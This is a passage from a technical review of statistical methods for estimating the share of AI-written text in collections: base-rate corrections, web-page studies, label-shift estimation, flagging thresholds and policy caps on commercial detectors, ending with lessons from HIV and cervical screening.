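Visokay and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 5.1 million web pages from 71 scans of the web between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Because they had deliberately oversampled heavily linked sites, they weighted the results to match the whole collection.

Their model divides pages into cells by language, length, domain type and how heavily other sites link to the domain. It estimates the base rate and the error rates of every cell together instead of applying a single correction, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the interval for the base rate. The false-positive rates come from the 30 pre-2022 scans, and the sensitivities come from benchmarks of AI text.

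Two detectors scored each page that contained English. The model assumes that their errors are independent once it is known whether a page is AI-written. Under that assumption, the probability that both flag a page is

πs₁s₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂

where the subscripts refer to Open Pangram and Binoculars. Similar expressions cover the cases where only one detector flags the page or neither does. On human text, the assumption held up very well. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old pages, against 5,422 expected by chance. On AI text, they tended to miss the same items, so pages that both detectors passed were weaker evidence of human writing than the model took them to be.

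The estimated base rate for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. It was 29.5% on .com domains, 20.4% on .net, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. It was 32.8% among English-only pages and 17.0% among pages with no English.

The interval is much too narrow to cover every source of error. For example, the model estimates a base rate of about 1.9% for December 2021, but Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021, so most of that 1.9% is probably false positives. If Open Pangram still makes the same mistakes, they inflate the 2026 estimate by about 1.5 points.

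The estimate could also be too low, and by a larger margin, if the model's sensitivity for Open Pangram is too high. The published diagnostics imply that the model's figure for English pages is at least 97% before 2022 and roughly 93% afterwards, near the top of the 66–100% range across benchmarks. If the true sensitivity were 72%, as on one large benchmark, the base rate for English-only pages would be about 43% instead of 33%.

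The second detector, Binoculars, did little to settle such questions because it was nearly useless on real web pages. The model estimated its initial sensitivity there at 4.6%, compared with 34% to 73% on benchmarks, so the base rate estimate effectively rests on one detector.

### Letting the error rates change

The error rates for 2019–2021 may not hold in 2026, since both human writing and AI models have changed. Visokay and colleagues therefore let each error rate shift once, at the start of 2022. They assumed in advance that large shifts were unlikely. Under this assumption, a false-positive rate of 4.5% could plausibly become anything from about 2% to 11%.

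They also tried other assumptions.

| Error rates after 2021 | Estimated base rate, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 27.7% |
| One shift (the published model) | 23.6% |
| One shift, with other settings | 22.3–24.2% |
| Gradual change from scan to scan (small pilot) | 9–22% |

The data clearly supported one shift over none, but couldn't show whether the change was a single shift or gradual. After 2021, a rise in the flagged share could mean more AI text or more false positives, and nobody had labelled any of the later pages to tell which. In the pilot, the more the false-positive rate could vary, the more of the rise it accounted for. Visokay and colleagues therefore say that the 23.6% figure depends on assuming a single shift.

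A figure as low as 9% seems unlikely, though. With a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, a base rate of 24% produces a flagged share of 20.7%. A base rate of 9% would produce the same share only if the false-positive rate were about 16%, more than triple its old value. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, a much weaker detector's false-positive rate didn't quite double over ten years. The pilot also showed AI text declining late in the period, when models were becoming better and more popular.

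The estimated differences between groups of pages are more reliable than the overall level. In every version with a shift and a time trend, .com had the highest base rate, .edu and .gov had the lowest, and AI text was most common on the least linked domains.

### Studies that report the flagged share

Many studies skip the correction. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages for the Pew Research Center. It flagged 10% of the pages online in July 2026, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The 10% includes old pages that were still online, while the 35% covers only recent writing. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random selection.

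Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which Pew Research Center treats as probable false positives. Correcting the 10% for false positives and missed pages gives 12.7% if the detector's sensitivity is 72%, or 9.6% if it is 95%. These errors therefore can't explain why Visokay and colleagues found a base rate of 33% for English-only pages.

The two studies looked at different collections. Pew scored all the text on a page and didn't require 500 characters of main text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages without their own restrictions. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range, so part of the gap remains unexplained. Different thresholds may account for some of it.

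The missing correction matters more for small groups. Open Pangram flagged 1.03% of .edu pages in the first half of 2026 (about 16 of 1,571), compared with about 0.5% in 2021 and 2022. False positives alone would therefore produce roughly half of the 2026 flags, so the uncorrected share is a poor guide to AI use on .edu sites.

Pew's data also help show whether false positives have multiplied since 2021. The researchers ran a stronger detector, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 of the pages, taken from seven scans, and found a similar rise in AI text. They had chosen Open Pangram's threshold to match Pangram 3.3, so the agreement on the level means little, but a single threshold can't make the two agree on a trend. If Open Pangram's false positives had tripled, its results would probably have diverged from Pangram 3.3's, unless both detectors' false positives had risen together. That is possible because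 the same company trained them.

Some researchers subtract the false-positive rate but don't divide by s − f. This gives a lower bound on the base rate, because s − f is never more than 1. In the earlier example, the lower bound is 7.5% and the full correction gives 11.1%. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of conference peer reviews that only subtracted the false-positive rate and a study of arXiv papers that used the full correction.

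### Counting words instead of judging texts

It is possible to estimate a base rate without deciding whether any single text is AI-written. Liang and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2024 to measure AI use in peer reviews for machine-learning conferences, and Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes it in detail. It works as follows:

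1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, and count how often each adjective appears in their sentences.
2. Have a language model write reviews of the same kind, and count the adjectives in those.
3. For every sentence x in the new reviews, use the two sets of counts to work out P(x), the probability of its adjectives in a human sentence, and Q(x), their probability in an AI sentence.
4. If α is the share of AI sentences, each new sentence has the probability (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). Find the α that makes the whole collection most probable.

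To see why this works, suppose a word appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 2% of AI sentences and 0.29% of all new sentences. Then α is (0.29 − 0.1)/(2 − 0.1), or 10%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the word as a very weak detector whose sensitivity is 2% and whose false-positive rate is 0.1%. Estimating α from one such word would require an enormous collection of sentences, so the method combines many words. "Meticulous", for example, became about 35 times as common in reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024.

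In tests on mixtures of human and AI reviews, the estimate from word counts was always within 2.4 percentage points of the true AI share. Three detectors of the time flagged nearly the same share of reviews whatever the true share was. Their sensitivity (s) was therefore about equal to their false-positive rate (f) on these texts, and the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't work when s − f is close to zero. Current commercial detectors are far better, so this comparison is no longer a reason to prefer counting words.

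The method found no significant increase after ChatGPT's release in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, where a general change in English would probably also have shown up. But the method depends on human word use staying the same. Ren and colleagues found that a version trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly attributed 15% of the sentences from 2020 to AI.

An error of 2.4 points is acceptable at a base rate of 15%, but at 1% it would be more than twice the rate itself. The method also estimates the share of sentences that are AI-written, not the share of people who used AI. If 10% of the sentences are AI-written, one reviewer in ten may have used AI for everything, or all of them may have used it for a tenth of their text. A school therefore can't use this method to find out how many students use AI, but the method may be ideal for a conference that wants to follow a trend without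 accusing anyone.

### Auditing a random sample

The estimates above all depend on error rates or word frequencies that may be out of date. An audit avoids this by drawing items at random, flagged or not, and using evidence independent of the detector to find out how people made each one. This evidence could be the draft history of an essay and a conversation with the student, or the producer's project files for a music track. The estimated base rate is the share of audited items that turn out to be AI-made.

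At a base rate of 24%, an audit of 300 items has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. At 1%, the same audit would typically find three AI-generated items, and the confidence interval would run from 0.2% to 2.9%, which is too wide to be much use.

Sampling flagged and unflagged texts separately gives a more precise estimate for the same number of audited texts. Suppose the detector flags 12% of texts, and an audit finds that 133 of 200 flagged texts and 7 of 200 unflagged texts are AI-written. The estimated base rate is 0.12 × 133/200 + 0.88 × 7/200, or 11.1%. The margin of error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 for 400 texts drawn at random from all texts. Auditing about 100 flagged and 300 unflagged texts would reduce it to 2.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. The same audit also measures precision (133/200) and the false-omission rate (7/200).

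Investigating only the flagged texts would leave out the seven unflagged AI texts, more than a quarter of all the AI texts in the collection. Texts that people have reported as suspicious can't replace a random sample either. Gelman and Carpenter warn that statistical adjustment can't correct a self-selected sample without strong assumptions. The same applies if many of the people selected for the audit refuse to take part, since those who used AI have more reason to refuse.

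The evidence in an audit also has error rates. If interviewers wrongly conclude that 2% of honest students used AI, an audit at a base rate of 1% has the same problem as the Santa Clara survey. Sometimes there is no good evidence. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the study appeared. An operator should count such cases as unresolved and calculate the base rate twice, first treating all of them as AI-written and then treating none of them as AI-written.

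### Choosing a method

The Rogan–Gladen correction is usually enough when the flagged share is several times the false-positive rate and the operator has a matching control corpus. Repeating it every month takes very little work. Calibrated detector scores, if available, can also provide an estimate. A full Bayesian model is worth the extra work when the collection has many parts with different error rates, or when decisions depend on an interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty. Counting words suits large collections of one kind of text where the base rate is at least several per cent and no individual items need to be classified.

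Audits are slow, so they make the most sense when the detector's error rates are in doubt. An audit of 400 random pages from August 2026 could settle the question that the web study left open. Its margin of error would be about 4 points at a base rate of 24% and 3 points at 9%, easily small enough to tell the two apart. The hard part would be getting the owners of 400 websites to say truthfully how they wrote their pages.

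## Correcting scores and thresholds for a new base rate

Once an operator has estimated the new base rate, they can adjust the detector's scores to match it without retraining the detector. The same arithmetic gives the new threshold, which also depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a miss.

### The odds correction

Suppose a detector calibrated on an even mix of human and AI texts gives an essay a score of 0.90. In that mix, nine AI texts have this score for every human text. But only 5% of the essays being checked are AI-written, or one for every 19 human essays. If the human and AI essays resemble the human and AI texts used for calibration, nine AI essays will get this score for every 19 human ones. The probability that the essay is AI-written is therefore 9/28, or about 0.32.

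The general rule follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, because the likelihood ratio of a score is the same before and after the change. Writing π₀ for the old base rate and π₁ for the new one, dividing the new odds by the old gives

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

| New base rate | Odds multiplied by | A score of 0.90 becomes | A score of 0.99 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
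| 50% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The correction can also raise scores, when the new base rate is higher than the one in the calibration data. If the developer had calibrated the detector on a collection with 1% AI texts, a score of 0.10 would become 0.79 at a base rate of 25%.

The correction changes the probability assigned to each text but keeps the texts in the same order, so it can't make a detector better at telling the two kinds of text apart.

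### Calibrating the score first

The formula treats the score as a true probability in the old mix, but many detectors' scores are not true probabilities. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. If only 91% of the texts that score 0.99 in an even mix are AI-written, the correct probability that such a text is AI-written at a base rate of 1% is 0.09, but applying the formula to the raw score gives 0.50.

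The usual repair for a two-class detector is Platt scaling, which works as follows:

1. Collect labelled texts that the developer didn't use for training, for example 1,000 from the control corpus and 1,000 from current AI models.
2. Convert each raw score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Find the numbers a and b for which a × (raw log-odds) + b, converted back to a probability, best predicts the labels.
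4. Check the result on other labelled texts. Of those with a calibrated score near 0.8, about 80% should be AI-written.

Setting a below 1 reduces overconfidence, and b removes an overall bias towards one class. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

The second number matters more here than in most uses of calibration. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that temperature scaling, a popular method that adjusts only *a*, often leaves the average score too high or too low. An error in the average carries over into an estimate of the base rate.

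The old base rate in the formula is the share of AI texts in the calibration sample. An operator who doesn't know what share a vendor used can't correct the vendor's score and has to calibrate it on their own labelled texts.

Scores of exactly 0 or 1 need special care because their odds are zero or infinite, so multiplying them changes nothing. The same problem arises if a first filter drops some AI texts before the detector scores them. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation of this kind of problem, in which a selector chose the possible labels for each item. The estimated base rates became steadily less accurate as the selector left out the right label more often.

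### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

An operator who has no separate estimate of the new base rate can get one from the scores themselves. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to do this with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for problems where some of the data, here the labels, are missing. The operator takes the average of the original scores as a first estimate, corrects the original scores to that estimate, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate. They then correct the original scores to the new estimate, average again, and repeat until the estimate stops changing.

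A detector calibrated at a 50% base rate gives five texts scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The scores average 0.42, so the first step lowers the estimated base rate from 50% to 42%. Correcting the five scores to a base rate of 42% lowers their average to 0.37, and correcting the original scores to 37% lowers it to 0.34. After about ten rounds, the estimate settles at 29%.

| Original score | Corrected to 42% | Corrected to 37% | Corrected to 29% |
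|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In the last column, the average equals the base rate used for the correction, so another round would change nothing. Averaging the original scores would have given 42%, which is too close to 50% because each of those scores reflects the old base rate.

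The final figure is the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a value that was only locally best, but Alexandari and colleagues later proved that there is only one peak, so the starting point doesn't matter.

Five texts are far too few. Saerens and colleagues describe a likelihood-ratio test for whether the base rate has changed. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of how many times more probable the scores are under the new estimate than under the old base rate. For two classes, a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The five scores give about 0.35 and are compatible with any base rate from zero to about 94%. About 60 texts with the same mix of scores would be enough to reject the old base rate of 50%.

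In their main experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on synthetic data with a 50% base rate and applied it to test sets of 1,000 items. When the true base rate was 20%, EM's average estimate was 21.4%. When it was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%. Correcting the scores to that estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true base rate would have raised it to 94.0%. When the base rate hadn't changed, correcting the scores lowered accuracy very slightly, so they recommend running the test for a change first.

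### Counting flags or using every score

The older approach, which Saerens and colleagues used for comparison, needs only the detector's verdicts. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) developed it for modern classifiers as black-box shift estimation. The method is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction when there are two classes. With more classes, the operator solves for the mix of classes that would produce the observed verdict counts.

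A second version averages scores instead of counting verdicts. If known human texts average 0.25, known AI texts average 0.75 and the new texts average 0.42, the estimated base rate is (0.42 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25), or 34%. Neither version requires calibrated scores. The detector can be biased or inaccurate as long as its average output differs between the two classes, though the estimate gets noisier as that difference shrinks.

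EM needs calibrated scores, and uncalibrated ones distort its estimate most when the target is rare. Suppose a detector gives only two scores, 0.95 and 0.05, but the calibrated scores for an even mix would be 0.90 and 0.10. At a true base rate of 10%, 18% of the texts get the high score, and EM estimates (0.18 − 0.05)/0.90, or 14.4%. At a true base rate of 1%, EM estimates 6.4%. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the error is proportional both to the miscalibration and to how far the base rate has moved from the one used for calibration.

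Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on image collections. On a collection of ten kinds of everyday object, with 8,000 images and the largest shift in base rates, EM with uncalibrated scores had nearly nine times the squared error of the black-box method that averages scores. Temperature scaling hardly helped. After a calibration that also corrected systematic bias in the scores, EM's error was about a fifth of the black-box method's.

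Garg and colleagues traced this advantage to the information the black-box method discards. A text scored 0.99 and one scored 0.60 each count as one flag, although the first is much stronger evidence. In their experiments, EM's squared error was two to ten times lower than the black-box method's, depending on the size of the shift. When a detector has only two possible scores and they are calibrated, no information is lost and the two methods give the same answer.

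Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) mostly confirm this ranking in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. Of the earlier methods, the black-box method did best on their object images when scores were uncalibrated or temperature-scaled, while EM usually beat it after calibration with a bias term. Their own method did better still, roughly halving EM's error in one middling case. It first accepts the detector's most confident classifications, then works through the less certain items one at a time, updating its estimate of the base rate after each.

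Nearly all of these comparisons used images, often with ten or more classes, so the margins may not carry over to a text detector with two classes. The need for calibration should still apply, because it follows from the mathematics. An operator with a few thousand labelled texts and a detector that gives graded scores can reasonably use EM. Counting flags is safer if the scores bunch at 0 and 1 or if there are too few labels to calibrate them.

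### When one of the classes has changed

All these methods assume that only the proportions of the classes have changed, and that each class looks the same as before. Without this assumption, a change in the scores isn't evidence of a change in the base rate. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states the assumption formally for its own test. As earlier sections described, both human and AI writing can change, and correcting the scores may then do more harm than leaving them alone.

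For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.5% checks texts of which 1% are AI-written. Human writing then changes, and the false-positive rate rises to 2%. The share of texts flagged goes from 1.4% to 2.9%. An operator who assumes that the error rates are unchanged will estimate a base rate of 2.7% and a precision of 83%. The base rate is still 1%, and precision has fallen from 65% to 31%. Correcting for the wrong base rate also raises every score, so a text that scored 0.90 on the even-mix scale now appears as 0.20 instead of 0.08, and any given threshold on the corrected scores flags more human texts.

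If AI writing has drifted, the operator will instead underestimate the base rate and lower all the scores too much. In the earlier example, where a new model cuts sensitivity from 95% to 34% at a base rate of 25%, the operator will estimate a base rate of 9% and correct a score of 0.90 to 0.47. Using the true base rate would have given 0.75. The detector was already missing most AI texts, and the corrected scores make it miss more.

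Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new labels. If only the proportions have changed, the old labelled texts, reweighted to the new base rate, should look like the new collection. For a detector whose scores fall into three bands, it runs like this:

1. Measure how the old labelled texts were spread. Suppose 0.5% of human texts scored high, 3% scored in the middle and 96.5% scored low, against 90%, 8% and 2% of AI texts.
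2. Estimate the new base rate. If 9.45% of the new texts score high, the estimate is 10%.
3. Work out what the other bands should contain. The middle band should have 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 3%, or 3.5% of the texts.
4. Compare this with the actual count. Among 10,000 new texts there should be about 350 in the middle band, give or take 40, or somewhat more if the labelled sample was small. If there are 600, at least one class has changed.

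The check needs more information than the estimate does. An operator who has only the share of texts flagged can always find a base rate that fits it exactly, so that share can't also be used to test the estimate. Lipton and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of features, with a statistical test that measures the distance between two samples. For text, the features might include sentence length and word frequencies as well as the score. Too broad a set of features can cause false alarms, because a new essay question will change the vocabulary and make the test fail even if the detector's error rates haven't changed.

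A failed test is good evidence that something has changed, but a pass is less conclusive because the test can miss some changes. If a new model's texts get the same spread of scores as human writing, the collection will look just like one with less AI text in it. Only labelled samples, such as recent human writing and fresh output from the new model, can distinguish these two cases.

### Thresholds from costs

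After correcting the scores, the operator still has to choose a threshold for flagging. At a base rate of 1%, keeping the threshold at 0.5 means flagging only texts that score above 0.99 on the even-mix scale. Zhang and colleagues found that, in their most extreme shifts, corrected scores raised overall accuracy but markedly lowered the share of each class that the classifier caught, averaged across classes, because it caught less of the rare classes.

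Accuracy treats false accusations and misses as equally bad, and they seldom are. Suppose a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a miss. If p is the probability that a text is AI-written, the expected harm is 20 × (1 − p) from flagging it and p from passing it. Flagging does less expected harm when p/(1 − p) is above 20, which means a corrected score above 20/21, or 0.952. If the score is uncorrected and still assumes an even mix of human and AI text, its odds have to exceed 20 × (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate of AI text.

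| Base rate | Odds needed on the even-mix scale | Score needed on that scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.952 |
| 25% | 60 | 0.984 |
| 5% | 380 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 0.9995 |

A score of 0.997 is more than six times as strong as one of 0.984, although the two look close. Scores this high are also hard to verify. In a band of scores where one text in 381 is human, an operator would need about 3,800 labelled texts to see ten human ones. If the calibration can't support a score that high, the rule implies that the operator shouldn't accuse anybody on the detector's score alone.

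The ratio of 20 is a judgment about how much worse it is to accuse an honest student than to let a dishonest one pass, and a teacher, a student and an exam board may well disagree about it.

### Holding precision fixed or holding the risk fixed

Many organisations would find it easier to agree on a target rate than on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. They could fix precision, by requiring that 95% of flags be right, or they could fix the false-positive rate, so that an honest writer always faces the same risk of being flagged, say 1 in 200 per text.

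The two policies come apart as the base rate changes. If precision is fixed at P, rearranging Bayes' rule gives the false-positive rate that the policy allows:

f = s × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

As AI use grows, π/(1 − π) rises, and the policy allows more false flags per human text. The table shows both policies applied to a detector that catches 90% of AI texts at a threshold that flags 0.5% of human texts. The detector's scores for human and AI texts follow normal curves of equal width.

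| Base rate | Risk per human text, with precision fixed at 95% | AI texts caught, with precision fixed at 95% | Precision, with the risk fixed at 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2,750 | 68% | 65% |
| 5% | 1 in 430 | 85% | 90% |
| 10% | 1 in 190 | 90% | 95% |
| 25% | 1 in 60 | 96% | 98% |
| 50% | 1 in 19 | 99% | 99% |

With precision fixed, an honest writer's risk of a false flag rises more than a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. Wrong flags per 10,000 texts checked rise from about 4 to 260, even though the number of human texts falls by almost half. At the bottom row's risk of 1 in 19 per essay, a student who hands in 40 essays has an 88% chance of at least one false flag, if the flags are independent. With the risk fixed at 1 in 200, that chance stays at 18%.

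The cost rule behaves like fixed precision in that whether an essay is flagged depends on how many other students use AI. An honest essay that scores 0.97 on the even-mix scale is safe when 5% of the class uses AI, but gets its author accused when 50% does.

### Policy caps on real detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested commercial detectors under the second kind of policy, which they call a policy cap. The institution chooses the highest false-positive rate it will accept, sets each detector's threshold to stay within that rate, and then compares how many AI texts each detector misses. Unlike a score of 0.9, the cap means the same thing for every detector.

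The human sample was 1,992 passages from before 2020. Half were extracts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The detectors were Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector built on the older language model RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2 output. Each range below spans the results for the four writing models.

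| Detector | Human texts flagged at a score of 0.5 | AI texts missed at 0.5 | AI texts missed under a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram can meet a strict cap on false positives without losing its ability to detect AI text. The evidence for Pangram is strong within this sample, but the evidence against GPTZero is weaker than its 100% miss rate suggests. GPTZero's scores cluster so tightly at the two ends of the scale that its false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. That is about 14 passages, four more than a 0.5% cap allows, and GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing.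 Allowing for sampling error, its true false-positive rate could be between 0.4% and 1.2%.

A detector like that effectively gives a yes-or-no answer, and correcting a score of 1 for a new base rate would leave it at 1. The operator should instead use the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is about 139 on these figures. At a base rate of 1%, a GPTZero flag is then 58% likely to be right.

The sample was too small to test the study's strictest cap, 0.01%. One false positive in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, and even zero would show only that the rate is probably below 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the results, so the results look slightly better than they would on new texts. And because half the passages came from novels, which were easy for the detectors to classify, a cap can hold on average while one genre exceeds it. If all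 ten false positives allowed under a 0.5% cap fell among the 300 reviews, one review in 30 would be wrongly flagged.

An operator doesn't have to use all of the 0.5% cap on false positives. Moving Pangram's threshold from 0.5 to the score that reaches the cap would catch about 17 more of every 1,000 AI texts. At a base rate of 1%, catching those 17 would add roughly 495 false flags, and precision could be no higher than 67%.

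The study used equal numbers of AI and human passages for each model, and some of its other measures make sense only for such a mix. It also reports results at the threshold that maximises sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, choosing that threshold means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false accusation. The study's cost per correctly flagged text, 2.3 cents for Pangram, is the fee divided by the sensitivity, as if every text checked were AI-written. At a 1% base rate, finding one AI text would cost about $2.28.

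A cap also doesn't limit how many AI passages a detector misses once writers try to avoid detection. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of the AI passages after the rewriting tool StealthGPT disguised them, depending on the genre and model, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

### Choosing between the policies

A good argument for fixed precision is that anyone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, and this policy keeps that likelihood constant. A panel that investigates every flag will waste the same share of its time each year. Fixed precision also avoids the worst failure of fixed risk, where most of the people accused at a low base rate may be innocent.

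The case for holding an honest writer's risk of a false flag constant is that honest writers can't control how many other people use AI and shouldn't lose protection because of them. This applies to differences between groups as well as changes over time. Suppose the base rates for international and domestic applicants were 69% and 39%, the shares with a flagged essay in the admissions study by Isley and colleagues. If a school set a separate threshold for each group to get equal precision at equal sensitivity, honest international applicants would face about three and a half times the risk of honest domestic ones.

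A fixed risk is also easier to check, because the operator needs only human texts, including recent ones. Fixed precision requires a current estimate of the base rate, and any error in that estimate carries over to the precision. If human writing changes so that the detector flags more of it, and the operator mistakes the extra flags for growing AI use, a fixed-precision policy will lead them to loosen the threshold when they should tighten it.

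For accusations against individuals, the second case seems stronger, provided the operator still calculates precision and doesn't treat a flag as proof when precision is low. The threshold then gives every honest writer the same protection, and the base rate determines how much more evidence an accusation needs. For decisions that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as leaving a track out of a music service's recommendations, fixed precision or a cost rule is often better. The operator then mostly cares about the total number of mistakes, and a wrongly flagged musician can ask for a second look.

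## Confirming flags, and what medical screening learned when disease became rarer

When a flag is too weak to act on by itself, an operator can check the item again using another method. Medical programmes have confirmed positive results this way for decades. Two of them had to rethink their methods after treatment or vaccination made new cases rarer among the people they tested.

### HIV: from two tests to three

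In 2008, Malawi's health services tested 1.3 million people for HIV, and 13% of the results were positive. In 2018 they tested 4.5 million, and only 3.1% were positive. About a million people in Malawi were living with HIV in both years, but the share of them receiving treatment had grown from 14% to 77%, and people already in treatment seldom need a test.

Tippett Barr, Lowrance and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, report these figures and propose a way to estimate the base rate among people who might still need testing. If a country has P adults, of whom H have HIV and A are in treatment, the adjusted rate is

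(H − A)/(P − A)

For Malawi in 2019, that was 215,000 out of 10.5 million, or 2.1%, compared with 8.9% of all adults. Zimbabwe's HIV rate was five times South Sudan's (12.8% against 2.5%), but their adjusted rates were close, at 2.9% and 2.1%. This was because Zimbabwe was treating 80% of its patients and South Sudan 18%.

A programme can also compare its results with this figure. Clinics in western Kenya were finding HIV in only 0.8% of the people they tested, although the adjusted rate there was 3.5%. Tippett Barr and colleagues found that staff weren't routinely offering the test everywhere they should have been.

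The World Health Organization (WHO) wants at least 99% of HIV diagnoses to be correct. Under its old guidance, countries where 5% or more of adults had HIV could diagnose people after two positive tests in a row, and other countries needed three. Once treatment had spread, the share of adults with HIV was the wrong base rate to use. By 2018, even in countries where at least 20% of adults had HIV, only about 5% or fewer of the people tested were positive. WHO (2019) therefore encouraged countries to move to three tests as the share of people testing positive fell below 5%. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) advises every country to use three, whatever its HIV rate.

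The procedure runs as follows:

1. Give everyone the first test. A negative result ends the process.
2. Give anyone who tests positive a second test, made by a different method or manufacturer. If it is negative, repeat the first test. Report the person as negative if the repeat is negative, and as inconclusive if it is positive.
3. If the first two tests are both positive, give a third. Diagnose HIV only if that is positive too. Otherwise, report an inconclusive result and ask the person to come back in 14 days.

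WHO gives modelled results for every 100,000 people tested:

| Share who have HIV | False diagnoses with two tests | Precision with two tests | False diagnoses with three tests | Precision with three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 99.6% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 99.1% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 95.4% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 91.2% | 1 | 99.8% |

If each test wrongly flags 2% of healthy people and the errors are independent, two tests in a row wrongly flag 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is about 40 people in 99,000. The model's figure of 47 is a little higher, presumably because it includes disputed results that went to another test. A third test cuts the number to about one.

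When 1% of the people tested have HIV, adding the third test raises the number of missed cases from 10 to 12 in every 1,000, and the number of inconclusive results from 41 to 87 per 100,000 people tested. It adds only $1,632, or 0.4%, to the cost of testing 100,000 people, because very few of them need the third test. That is about $35 for each false diagnosis prevented.

For Malawi, WHO projected that the share of positive results would fall to 1.5% by 2025. Precision would then be below 97% with two tests and above 99.9% with three. The estimated extra cost of the third test was under 2% in 2019 and about 0.6% in 2025.

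These are all model results. A study that WHO cites used survey data from Nigeria, where 1.4% of people had HIV, and found that two tests gave a precision of 94%. Two independent tests that each wrongly flag 2% of people without HIV should have given 97%, so there were about twice as many false positives as this calculation predicts. The tests may have been worse than their specifications, or both may have reacted to the same harmless substances in some people's blood. Staff may also have mixed up samples.

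WHO recommends that before choosing its three tests, a country run a study to find products that share as few false positives as possible. Before a patient starts treatment, a different health worker should repeat the whole procedure, ideally at another site, to catch labelling errors.

WHO also warns against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. With a tiebreaker, someone whose second test was correctly negative can still get a diagnosis if the third is wrong. At a false-positive rate of 2% per test, adding a tiebreaker roughly doubles the rate of false diagnoses, from 0.04% to 0.08%. In one study, tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false positives. An operator who uses a third AI detector to settle a disagreement between two makes the same mistake.

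### Cervical screening after vaccination

According to *Sustained impact of bivalent HPV immunisation on CIN incidence*, Scotland has had an organised cervical screening programme since 1990 and began vaccinating girls in 2008 against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. In the traditional screening test, cytology, laboratory staff examine a sample of cells under a microscope. Women with abnormal cells may have a colposcopy, a closer examination of the cervix, and a biopsy can then show whether they have a serious precancerous change.

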